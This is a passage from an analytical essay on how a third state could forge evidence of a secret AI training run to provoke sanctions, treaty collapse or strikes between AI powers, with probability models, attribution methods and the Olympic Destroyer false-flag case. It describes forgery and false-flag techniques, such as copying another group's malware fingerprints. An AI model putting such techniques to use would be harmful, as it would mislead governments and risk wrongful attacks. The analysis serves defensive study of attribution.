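*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what rivals might do with no agreed limit on AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival become the sole owner of superintelligence, because the rival would then either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers.

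*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of actions that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. To keep rivals from misreading one another, the paper recommends explaining the ladder in advance, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

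A false accusation would meet fewer obstacles under MAIM than under the MIRI draft, because MAIM sets no deadline for an answer, has no council and requires no finding. Instead, a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

The dossier's content would also change. Without a legal limit, a training run of 10^26 FLOP breaks no rule, so C would have to allege something more frightening. This would most likely be an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI research that AI systems carry out with no human involvement. That charge is much harder to check from outside. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images can show a data centre's capacity but not which algorithms it is running. C could also make claims about a real building that everybody can see, whereas under a treaty that limits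 computation the dossier has to describe a hidden building that may turn out not to exist.

The ladder helps B in one way, because A's agents must get close to a project to sabotage it covertly, and they may notice if it does not exist. Hendrycks and colleagues think that espionage against most AI companies is easy. If they are right, A could check the dossier without B's permission, but it would have to do so before escalating further.

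AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is the most relevant criticism. A state might see its rival stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the rival is only preparing a national cloud service. Chips and data centres are also incomplete measures of progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that it had built unusually cheaply. If a breakthrough could come quickly, waiting for better information feels dangerous, and each side may attack because it expects the other to. The commentary also mentions disinformation, but only the kind that a state spreads to make its own progress look smaller. State C would instead make B's progress look larger, and A's usual suspicion that B is hiding something would make C's claim easier to believe.

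Soon after the strategy appeared, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state might sabotage a project too early because of poor intelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller adds that a state may launch a preventive attack in response to a rival's "real or imagined progress", and that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts do. Forged evidence of secret training would be meant to change those beliefs.

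Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and a government can see it coming and knows who ordered it. AI develops in small steps, so no single step clearly crosses a red line that would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a rival, because sabotage may fail, a state can rebuild its data centres, and a government that fears nuclear retaliation may decide not to attack.

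Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They accept that poor visibility could lead to mistaken escalation, but attribute this risk to the race for superintelligence, which MAIM did not create. They name an intelligence recursion as a red line and expect one to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They argue that deterrence can work with vague limits, as it seems to have done for cyberattacks on the American power grid. They also say MAIM does not require anyone to attribute sabotage, because the risk of sabotage deters even when nobody knows who did it.

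Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is persuasive on the general point, since governments would fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not anyone had named the policy. It is less persuasive on forged evidence. Vague limits may deter a state that is deciding how far to go, but they also let an accuser present many kinds of alleged activity as a threat. Unattributed sabotage adds to the risk because large training runs often suffer faults, and if B expects sabotage, it may blame A for an ordinary breakdown or for damage C did. The inspections Hendrycks and Khoja want would help with all of these problems, but they would require some kind of agreement.

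### How likely the accusation is to be true

Once the dossier arrives, A has to estimate the probability that B is cheating, with or without a treaty. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that B has a secret run. If B has one, there is a 30 per cent chance that evidence like this would surface. If B does not, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody mounts a forgery campaign, which has a 90 per cent chance of producing a convincing dossier. In that case there is also a 1 per cent chance that analysts mistake something innocent for a prohibited training run.

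In 100,000 situations like this one, B would be cheating in 1,000, and a genuine dossier would appear in 300 of those. In the other 99,000, forgers would mount 990 campaigns and succeed in 891, while honest mistakes would produce another 990 dossiers. A would therefore receive 2,181 dossiers, of which about 14 per cent would be true, 41 per cent forged and 45 per cent mistakes.

The dossier is strong evidence by ordinary standards. It is about sixteen times as likely to appear if B is cheating as if B is innocent, and it raises A's estimate of the chance that B is cheating from 1 per cent to 14 per cent. But B is still six times as likely to be innocent as guilty, because secret runs were rare to begin with. A good lie detector gives many false alarms for the same reason when it tests a workforce with very few thieves.

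These inputs are illustrative. No AI agreement has ever operated, so nobody has a record from which to estimate any of them. Changing one at a time shows which matter most:

| Assumption changed | Chance that B is cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| A's initial belief is 0.1% instead of 1% | 2% |
| A's initial belief is 10% instead of 1% | 64% |
| Nobody forges evidence | 23% |
| The chance of a forgery campaign is 10% instead of 1% | 3% |

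A's initial belief about B has the largest effect on its conclusion. Two governments with different opinions of B could read the same pages and reasonably put the chance that B is guilty at 2 per cent and 64 per cent, so an adviser is wrong to insist that the dossier settles the matter by itself. The row without forgers shows that B would probably be innocent even if A could prove that nobody had forged the dossier, because an honest mistake would remain the likelier explanation.

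### When A might act anyway

A government may act on an accusation it thinks is probably false. By the earlier calculation, attacking has the lower expected loss once the chance of guilt exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the harm from a wrongful strike and D is the harm from a missed violation. If A thinks a missed violation would be 20 times as harmful as a wrongful strike, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

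Given the dossier, there is a 14 per cent chance that B is cheating, so A would strike. If a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 1 and holding back while B cheats counts as a loss of 20, the expected loss is about 2.8 from holding back and 0.86 from striking. Leaders who followed this reasoning correctly would attack an innocent country in about 86 of every 100 such cases. C can therefore provoke a strike without convincing A that the charge is true. Raising A's estimate from 1 per cent to about 5 is enough, which takes evidence five times as probable if B is guilty as if B is innocent.

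If A thought a missed violation more than 99 times worse than a wrongful strike, the threshold for attacking would fall below 1 per cent, the probability A gave to a violation before it had any evidence. Under the rule, A would then attack even without a dossier, which shows that the reasoning has gone wrong. A government that accepted MIRI's forecast that superintelligence would probably kill everyone could easily reach such a ratio. The model leaves out at least three things that this government ought to consider before acting on it.

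The most important factor is time. The 5 per cent threshold assumes that A must strike now or never. If A can instead wait a week and check, and a week's delay against a guilty B would do only a hundredth of the harm of missing the violation, D falls from 20 to 0.2. A should then strike at once only if it is more than 83 per cent sure. A forged dossier is much more dangerous if it convinces A that there is no time to check.

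The calculation also assumes that a strike always works and does A no harm if B is guilty. If a strike did A the same harm whether or not B was guilty, and stopped the run only a third of the time, the threshold would rise to 15 per cent, just above the probability the dossier supports. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether sabotage would succeed therefore weaken the deterrent but also give A a reason for caution.

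The ratio of 20 is a guess about what superintelligence would do. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed it would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everybody else. A reader who had studied the question replied beneath the essay that the figure was below 10 per cent. If D fell in the same proportion, from 20 to 4, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent and A would hold back. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, is similarly sceptical. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or defend itself perfectly against one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose lowering D by making a country resilient enough to survive a rival's lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on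 the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends resilience and mutual restraint instead of threats of preventive war.

An inspection could greatly change A's estimate. Suppose an inspection would detect a real run four times out of five, and it finds nothing. The chance that B is cheating falls from 14 per cent to about 3, which is below the threshold even if A still thinks a missed violation 20 times worse. B's answer to the request also changes the estimate. If a guilty B would refuse nine times out of ten and an innocent one three times out of ten, a refusal raises A's estimate to 32 per cent, while consent lowers it to about 2 even before an inspection. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how much an innocent B could lose by using its veto.

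### If A imposes sanctions

A would probably start with sanctions, since Article XII places them before force and A's leaders can impose them under domestic law without anyone's consent. B would block a collective call for sanctions, so A would act alone or with its allies. Under the draft, chip sales between member states normally go ahead, but A would presumably stop them.

Sanctions can do little about the alleged training run, because B would already have the chips for a run that had begun. But they punish B, slow its next project and show A's public that the government has responded, which makes them attractive to leaders who only half believe the dossier.

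Sanctions are formally the easiest of the three outcomes to reverse, because A can lift them in a day, but some of the damage would remain. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually last only a few years, so a two-year ban would deprive B of much of a generation of hardware. B would pay its own companies to make replacements, and those companies would lobby against a return to foreign suppliers. Exposing the forgery might not end the sanctions, as the blockade of Qatar showed.

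The main advantage of sanctions is that the agreement survives. Inspectors keep working, the CTB keeps its records of chips, and A and B keep talking. Any of these might eventually show that the alleged run never happened.

### If the agreement collapses

Under Article XV, a state must give twelve months' notice before leaving. During that year it must remove or permanently disable every chip cluster larger than sixteen H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues deliberately made withdrawal hard because if one power left to race for superintelligence, others might follow.

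No government that believed its rival was cheating would accept those terms, since it would be giving up its AI industry while its rival kept cheating. A would more probably declare that B's breach had released A from its obligations, send the inspectors home and start training. The draft's notes include a similar case. The United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either.

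If A observed the notice period, a year would probably be long enough to expose the forgery, since most earlier forgeries came to light within a month. But A has the least reason to wait out that year when it is frightened.

Collapse is much harder to undo than sanctions. Within a few months of a collapse, either country could finish a training run as large as the one in the dossier. If investigators then proved that C had forged the dossier, both governments might want the agreement back, but each would have a model far over the old limit. Its weights would fit on a few storage drives, and the staff who built it would still know how to build another. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems from being trained because, once they exist, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how they build new ones. A restored agreement would therefore have to be more intrusive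 than the one that collapsed, and it would have to account for any chips that A or B had moved without inspection.

During those months, B would start training because A had, which would make the forgery look true in hindsight. A satellite image of B's new data centre, for example, could appear to confirm the dossier's claims. Analysts would also lose the baseline they had used to judge B's honesty.

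### If A strikes

A would have several ways to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks, some of which leave few signs of intrusion, and they note that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. The notes to the MIRI draft mention the possibility that the two powers could install switches in each other's chip clusters, which would let either one permanently shut down the other's clusters. Such a switch would spare lives, but a leader who was briefly deceived could use it to destroy a rival's AI industry.

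Because there is no secret run, a strike would hit something else. The building might hold commercial servers, military computers or nothing at all. If A's cyberattack produced no visible effect, A might conclude that the attack had failed and escalate to missiles, or conclude that it had succeeded and B was hiding the damage. Neither conclusion would lead A to consider that it had attacked the wrong target.

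B would know that the charge behind the attack was false, so it may well decide that A invented it as an excuse and that more attacks are coming. Article XII would forbid B to retaliate, but B would have little reason to respect an article that A had just used against it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States announced in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If B were the United States, or had a similar policy, a strike meant to be limited might escalate.

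B could replace its chips and buildings within a few years if A paid for them, but nobody could reverse the deaths. Exposing the forgery early enough might still greatly affect B's decision about whether to strike back. But public attribution took at least seven weeks in the earlier cases, and B would have to decide within hours or days of a missile attack.

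## Finding out who forged the evidence

After a strike on a site that held no secret training run, B's leaders would immediately want to know who had caused it, and A's leaders soon would too. Investigators can seldom answer that quickly, partly because they have four separate questions to answer. Did B train the model? If not, did somebody fabricate the evidence, or did an analyst misread genuine evidence? If it was fabricated, who did it? Did they act for a government or another sponsor? Investigators can answer any one of these and still not know the answer to the next.

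### Falsity, forgery, authorship and sponsorship

Inspectors can establish that an allegation is false without learning how it arose. If they open the building that the dossier describes and find a warehouse, B did not train a model there, but they can't tell from the warehouse whether an analyst confused two addresses or somebody invented the whole story.

Proving that a document is forged requires a contradiction that no honest mistake could produce. One letter in the Niger papers bore the name of a minister who had left office eleven years earlier. This proved that somebody had made the papers up, but more than two decades later no government has said who. Investigators can also expose a forgery before anyone knows whether the allegation it supports is true.

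Establishing authorship means naming the person or group that did the work. If the newspaper Dawn was right, the man who telephoned Pakistan's president in 2008 was a prisoner with a smuggled phone. That would identify the caller, but it would not show whether anyone outside the prison had asked him to make the call.

Sponsorship is usually the hardest thing to establish. The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* reports that investigators can often trace the area a cyberattack came from, but have much more trouble deciding whether the hackers acted for their country or for themselves. A government may order a forgery, pay for one, learn of one and let it go ahead, or only benefit from it. An official who says State C was "behind" a dossier should specify which of these the evidence supports.

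Investigators do not always make these findings in this sequence. Egypt knew within months that Israel had directed the 1954 bombings, but Israel never officially established who gave the order.

Each finding justifies a different response. Once A knows that the allegation is false, it can lift its sanctions. Proof of forgery should also make A distrust other evidence that came through the same channel and expect another attempt. A court can try the forger once identified, but A needs to establish who sponsored the forgery before it punishes a state. If A waited to identify the sponsor before admitting that the allegation was false, it would keep punishing B for something it didn't do.

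Overall confidence also falls when each finding depends on the one before. Suppose investigators are 95 per cent sure that somebody forged the dossier, 80 per cent sure that group X did it if anyone did, and 60 per cent sure that C gave the order if X did it. The chance that C ordered X to forge the dossier is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46 per cent. C is therefore more likely innocent of that charge than guilty, even though each separate judgement is more likely right than wrong.

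### Lines of inquiry

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) draws on interviews with people in security companies and governments to describe how investigators work. Technicians establish how an intrusion happened, analysts combine the technical findings with other intelligence to build competing explanations, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows along the way, since the intruders' program may show how they got in but rarely what they wanted. Much of this also applies to investigating a forged dossier.

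Investigators can start by asking each person who held the dossier where it came from, when, and whether it was an original or a copy. The answers may show that several reports share one source, as the Niger reports did. They may also show that the route required inside knowledge, such as which official in A already suspected B. Rid and Buchanan advise giving more weight to the possibility of an insider when an operation depended on information that is hard to get. Tracing the dossier to its earliest known holder does not prove that this person made it, because a courier may have been deceived too. Investigators also lose the trail wherever somebody used an anonymous channel, such as the one the MIRI draft provides for whistleblowers.

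Technical traces are the marks that tools and habits leave in files. Intruders reuse software and servers, so investigators can often connect a new operation to an old one. They also look at working hours. When the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors noted that the officers' servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Language can also help. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang and Spanish computer settings in spying software whose servers were mostly outside the Spanish-speaking world. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language clues are both easy to fake.

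An unusual capability is harder to fake than a habit. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, required testing on centrifuges of the same model, which very few governments could obtain. Similarly, a dossier with accurate, unpublished details of B's data centres could come only from somebody with access to those details. Forgers also make mistakes that can identify them. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a request for technical help, which included an email address containing his real name.

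Human sources and intercepted conversations are often the only way to identify a sponsor. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources available to investigators their "aperture". In 1998, American officials discovered that intruders had been taking data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Investigators began with the computers, then added signals intelligence and informants. They also used old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Together, this evidence allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. But informants can lie, and some took part in the plot themselves. The forged order that Avri Elad presented in the Lavon affair came from a man inside the operation.

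Payment records can link people who deny knowing one another, since somebody may have paid for the forger's time and equipment or for a go-between to deliver the dossier. But a payment does not reveal what the payer thought it was for, and a forger can buy services through a country it wants investigators to suspect. Sometimes the forger's only motive is money, as the FBI reportedly concluded about the Niger papers.

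Motive is the easiest kind of evidence to argue about and the weakest. If five governments would gain equally from the end of the agreement, motive alone leaves each with a 20 per cent chance of being the sponsor. It is useful mainly for deciding where to look, and it also lets investigators' prejudices into the inquiry. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that local Shia activists attacked the state oil company and assume that Iran directed them, because they expected Iranian involvement. To guard against this, Rid and Buchanan recommend that senior officials press for alternative explanations, and that a separate team repeat the whole inquiry if enough is at stake.

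Two limits affect every line of inquiry. The first is time, because political leaders may act before investigators finish, and Rid and Buchanan conclude that less time means worse attribution. The second is that governments put effort into attribution roughly in proportion to the damage they have suffered. As long as A believes the dossier, it thinks it has gained a valuable secret and suffered no damage. A would therefore start looking for a forger only after it began to doubt the dossier, and by then couriers may have left and records may no longer exist.

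### Olympic Destroyer

The best-documented false flag of recent years took place at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. As the opening ceremony approached on 9 February, a malicious program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors, wireless internet and the Games' website. Spectators could not print their tickets, and some seats stayed empty. The program also disabled the gates and lifts at a nearby ski resort. It stole passwords, used them to copy itself to other computers, and then deleted files.

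Within about two weeks, different people had connected the Olympic Destroyer malware to three countries. Intezer, an Israeli company, found that it shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool that a Chinese group had used. Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco, noted that the Chinese tool was itself based on Mimikatz, which anybody can download. Talos also found similarities to NotPetya, a destructive program that the British government blamed on Russia in February 2018.

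Other features resembled the work of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Olympic Destroyer wiped only the beginning of large files, as Lazarus's offshoot Bluenoroff had done. It also looked for a file whose name resembled those used in the theft from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Talos thought these clues weak because researchers had already published both details, so anyone could have copied them. Recorded Future, another security company, saw similarities to both Chinese and North Korean code and did not name a culprit.

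Then a much stronger clue seemed to settle the matter. Windows programs built with Microsoft's standard software normally contain a hidden record called the Rich header, which lists the tools that made the program and how many parts each tool produced. On 13 February, Kaspersky's automated comparison system found that the record in Olympic Destroyer's file-deleting component matched Bluenoroff's exactly and matched no other file in the company's collection, harmless or malicious.

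Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* explains why the company's researchers became suspicious. Lazarus normally protected its software with passwords of thirty characters or more, but Olympic Destroyer used "123". The sister of North Korea's leader had attended the ceremony, which made a North Korean attack on it hard to explain. The researchers therefore compared the record with the program by hand.

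The record did not match the program. It listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, Microsoft programming software from 1998, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces and referred to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the record from a Bluenoroff file. The company also found a second version of the program, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, with a genuine record. This version lacked the first one's one-hour delay before shutting computers down, and its timestamp was later than the start of the attack on the hotels. The attackers had apparently changed the program in a hurry and forgotten to fake the record again.

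Kaspersky announced the forgery within four weeks of the attack. ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018) reported it on 9 March. According to SBS, Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk was certain that the attackers had planted a false fingerprint but did not know who they were. Some readers might have doubted the findings because Kaspersky is a Russian company and Russia was a suspect, but anyone with a copy of the program could check the mismatch.

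Kaspersky also traced the purchase of a server the attackers had used. The server was in Argentina, and a Bulgarian firm had sold it to a customer who connected through a Norwegian address belonging to a commercial service that hides its users' locations. A related website had Swedish contact details, and its email address led to a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended. The attackers' choice of services resembled that of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but Kaspersky said somebody might be framing Sofacy as well.

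By then, unnamed American officials had already told The Washington Post that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had carried out the attack and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) covered their claim on 25 February, sixteen days after the ceremony. South China Morning Post's *Russia 'hacked the Olympics'* (2018) added that analysts suspected retaliation for the ban on Russia's team over doping. In *Russians Hacked the Olympics* (2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that motive. He thought an attacker who blamed North Korea was more likely trying to disrupt something between the two Koreas and the United States, and added, "But I don't know." If he was right, the operation was close to the kind of provocation associated with catalytic war. It did not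 work, and the leaders of the two Koreas held a summit in April.

The United States and Britain officially attributed the attack to Russia on 19 October 2020, two years and eight months after it happened. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) judged the attack "almost certainly (95%+)" the work of the GRU's Unit 74455, which had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. On the same day, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) named six officers of that unit and accused two of them of writing parts of the program. It gave the ban on Russian athletes as the motive. No court has tested the charges.

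In February 2018 the officials had therefore said much the same as their governments did in 2020, but outsiders could not check their claims, and Kaspersky dismissed the newspaper reports as rumour. If B's alleged training run took a hundred days, proof of forgery after four weeks would have come in time to affect A's decision, while an official attribution after 32 months would have come long after the run could have finished.

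### How much a matching clue proves

Olympic Destroyer shows why a resemblance to a known group may prove very little. If investigators suspect group X of forging the dossier, and the main alternative is that somebody else is imitating X, they would expect the dossier to resemble X's work in either case.

If security companies have written about one of X's habits, finding it in the dossier is weak evidence that X made it, because an imitator can read the same articles. If the habit would show 90 per cent of the time in X's own work and 80 per cent of the time in an imitator's, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, which barely favours X. A habit that investigators noticed but never disclosed is stronger evidence, because an imitator would reproduce it only by luck or through a leak. If that happened 5 per cent of the time, and X still showed the habit 90 per cent of the time, the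 ratio would be 0.9 / 0.05, or 18.

The last column of the table assumes that investigators began with a 25 per cent suspicion of X.

| Clue | Probability if X did it | Probability if someone imitates X | Likelihood ratio | Chance that X did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public habit present | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Public habit absent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Undisclosed habit present | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 86% |
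| Undisclosed habit absent | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 3% |

An undisclosed habit is thus useful evidence whether it is present or absent, because its absence almost clears X. Several public habits together are a poor substitute. Ten of them would multiply to a ratio of only about 3.2 even if they were independent. They would not be, since an imitator who copies one published habit will probably copy the rest from the same article, so ten matches might be little stronger evidence than one.

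The 5 per cent figure is a guess about what the imitator knows, and it can be badly wrong. Few people outside the profession had heard of Rich headers in 2018, so an investigator might reasonably have given a matching one a ratio of 18 or more. But the attackers knew about them and had apparently counted on somebody finding the match. If the chance of imitation had been 30 per cent, the ratio would have been only 3.

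A faction inside A's intelligence service could also forge the evidence, copying X's undisclosed habits from the service's file on X. Before A treats such a habit as a sign that X was the forger, it should check who had access to the file.

### Whether to publish forensic methods

Publishing a clue makes it less useful next time. Suppose that disclosing X's secret habit raises the chance that an imitator copies it from 5 to 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 1.5, and the same match now raises a 25 per cent suspicion only to 33 per cent. Kaspersky published its full analysis of the false record, so the next forger can study it. But Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reported that Kamluk's team at Kaspersky had found other traits, which he declined to disclose for the time being.

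Rid and Buchanan favour more openness than intelligence agencies like. Publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets other experts correct and extend the analysis, and helps possible victims protect themselves. It can also produce new evidence, because the people responsible react to what is published. The operators of one Spanish-language spying program dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report, while those behind another, Flame, took nearly two weeks. A slow shutdown may mean a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

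These arguments are strongest for evidence about a case that is already over. If investigators can prove that a dossier existed before an article described a habit found in it, the habit keeps its full value as evidence, because nobody could have copied it from the article. Publishing later therefore does less harm to the evidence if investigators have dated copies of every document and a record of who held them. Methods that test whether a document is consistent with itself also stay more useful after publication than lists of a group's habits, because a forger who knows about such a test must still make every part of the forgery agree with the rest.

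A sensible agency would publish how it knows that a dossier is forged as soon as it can, but keep secret some of what it knows about particular forgers. This would make it harder to convince others when it names a forger, because the undisclosed habits that best identify a forger are the evidence the agency would least want to reveal.

### Did the accused or the accuser do it?

Proving that evidence was forged does not prove that an outsider forged it. B might have forged clumsy evidence against itself, expecting A or independent experts to expose it. After that embarrassment, A's leaders and allies would be slower to believe a second dossier, even a genuine one. This would help B if it was cheating or planning to. Talos saw a similar danger in wrong attributions, since a guilty country can answer an accusation by citing an outside analyst's mistake.

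In the Olympic case, Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus had planted a false copy of its own fingerprint so that the discovery of the fake would clear it. The researchers thought this unlikely, because such a plan depends on the investigators' skill and could easily fail. Lazarus also had no rational motive for the attack, and the methods were not its own. By forging evidence against itself, B would also risk provoking sanctions or a strike if A did not notice the mistakes.

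The accuser may also have forged the evidence itself. On the night of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized the German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Germany's responsibility came to light after the Nazi government had fallen, when Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, testified that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the SS security service, had ordered it.

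Investigators should treat these as competing hypotheses and write down in advance what each one predicts. Otherwise they can make any dossier fit any suspect, by treating mistakes as deliberate and the absence of mistakes as proof that an intelligence service made it. Suppose that, before examining a forged dossier, they think there is a 70 per cent chance that an outsider made it, a 20 per cent chance that A's own government did, and a 10 per cent chance that B did. The dossier then turns out to be clumsy. They estimate that an outsider's forgery would be clumsy 30 per cent of the time, A's 20 per cent, and B's 90 per cent, because B wants people to notice the forgery.

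| Who forged it | Before | Chance of a clumsy forgery | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| A's own government | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| B itself | 10% | 90% | 26% |

The probability that B forged the evidence more than doubles, but an outsider is still the most likely forger because many forgers do poor work. These starting figures are invented, and a government that already distrusted B would choose different ones.

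Timing can help identify the forger. If B had a detailed rebuttal ready before it could have seen the dossier, B probably knew what was in it. If A had settled on its response before the dossier arrived, as American officials alleged of the UAE's plans for Qatar, A's own government becomes a stronger suspect. An early plan is weaker evidence against A than it seems, though, because a clever outsider would also choose an accuser that was already looking for an excuse. Investigators would learn more from A's willingness to let others examine the original documents, although an honest government might refuse because it needs to protect a source.

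### What formal models find about blame

The formal work on attribution concerns cyberattacks, but it applies fairly directly to forgers. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) describes a system for handling contradictory clues. The system uses two separate models. One holds background facts with probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that a program contains a hint about its author's country. The other holds the conclusions that an analyst might draw, which may conflict. The system compares the competing arguments, keeps those that no other argument defeats, and shows the analyst why. A conclusion that some actor carried out an operation always remains open to challenge, however strong the evidence. The system cannot check whether the probabilities are right, but readers of its output can find the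 assumption on which the answer depends.

A government that knows the culprit may still do better to keep quiet. *Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a game in which the victim decides whether to blame a suspected attacker. The best decision depends on what the victim knows, what each outcome is worth, and whether the attacker is vulnerable to blame. Co-author Robert Axelrod told R&D World that public blame and retaliation are not always the right response, because some attackers are not vulnerable. Suppose that, compared with staying silent, state A gains 10 by naming the forger C if C depends on trade and allies, but loses 5 if C shrugs off the charge and leaves A looking weak. A should then name C only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that C is vulnerable.

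The model also covers when a mischievous third party can undermine peace between two others. A state that promptly blames its usual rival deters that rival better but is easier to provoke with planted evidence. In a university announcement by Moore, Axelrod urged policymakers to estimate the quantities in the model before an attack. For A, this would mean deciding in calm times how sure it must be before it accuses anyone.

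*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models several potential attackers and one defender, who receives an unreliable signal about who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty party. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose only X and Y could have made a certain kind of forgery, and the traces fit them equally well. If both forge equally often, a new forgery is equally likely to be from either. If X starts to forge nine times as often as Y, a new forgery looks 90 per cent likely to be X's. Y can then forge with much less fear of punishment, and as Y forges more, suspicion of X falls and X grows bolder too.

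Better attribution can strengthen or weaken deterrence in this model. It helps to detect more attacks if the attackers are as easy to identify as before, to have fewer false alarms, and to miss an attack rather than blame the wrong party for it. It can hurt to detect more attacks that are hard to attribute, or to seek too much certainty. In an invented example of the problem with certainty, A punishes whenever it is at least 70 per cent sure who is responsible. Its present methods leave it 75 per cent sure that X made each of a hundred forgeries, so it punishes X every time, wrongly in 25 cases. A better method then proves that X made 50 of them and leaves A only 50 per cent sure about the rest. A stops punishing X for those, which ends the wrongful punishments but lets X escape punishment for 25 of the 75 forgeries it made.

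The defender can repair some of this damage by committing in advance to a retaliation policy, although Baliga and his co-authors find that promising to retaliate more after every signal is not always best. A might therefore announce that it will penalise a proven forger even when the evidence about the sponsor is incomplete, but keep its harshest penalties for cases with stronger proof.

### AI on both sides

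AI makes some kinds of imitation easier because a language model can write fluently in many languages and produce text or code in another author's style. The grammar and typing errors that once helped investigators will therefore become rarer, and whatever researchers have published about a group's style will be easier to copy. In the likelihood ratio, this raises the chance that an imitator reproduces a publicly known habit, but AI helps much less with habits that nobody has written down.

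AI can also speed up attribution. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024) reviewed methods that automatically compare malicious programs, network logs and reports. They expected automation to save time, handle more data than people can read, and reduce human error and bias. Their main example is the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which intruders hid malware in updates to widely used business software. A security company discovered the campaign in December 2020, and analysts connected it to a Russian group through similarities in code, infrastructure, methods and targets. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, so a well-resourced inquiry with several kinds of evidence took four months.

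Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the difficulty of quick or exact attribution among 48 features said to characterize cyber conflict. He concludes that, overall, AI will improve some aspects of cyber conflict, hinder others and leave some unchanged, but he calls his individual assessments preliminary. Weinberg (2025), in *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution*, still describes attribution as a central challenge and proposes using AI agents for forensic work, though the idea has had little testing.

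The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship in 2026 shows the danger of trusting automated analysis too quickly. Olympic Destroyer is a more precise example, because Kaspersky's automated system matched it perfectly to the wrong group. People who thought the answer too convenient then checked it by hand. A system trained on known samples learns to recognise the same habits that a forger can study, and the better it recognises them, the more confidently it will mistake a good imitation for the real thing.

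AI is likely to make the technical traces in a dossier quicker to analyse but less conclusive. Payment records, records of who handed over the dossier and testimony from people who took part should become more important. AI can search this material faster, but investigators still need banks, companies and foreign governments to cooperate in providing it, which takes much longer.

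## Proving it to other states

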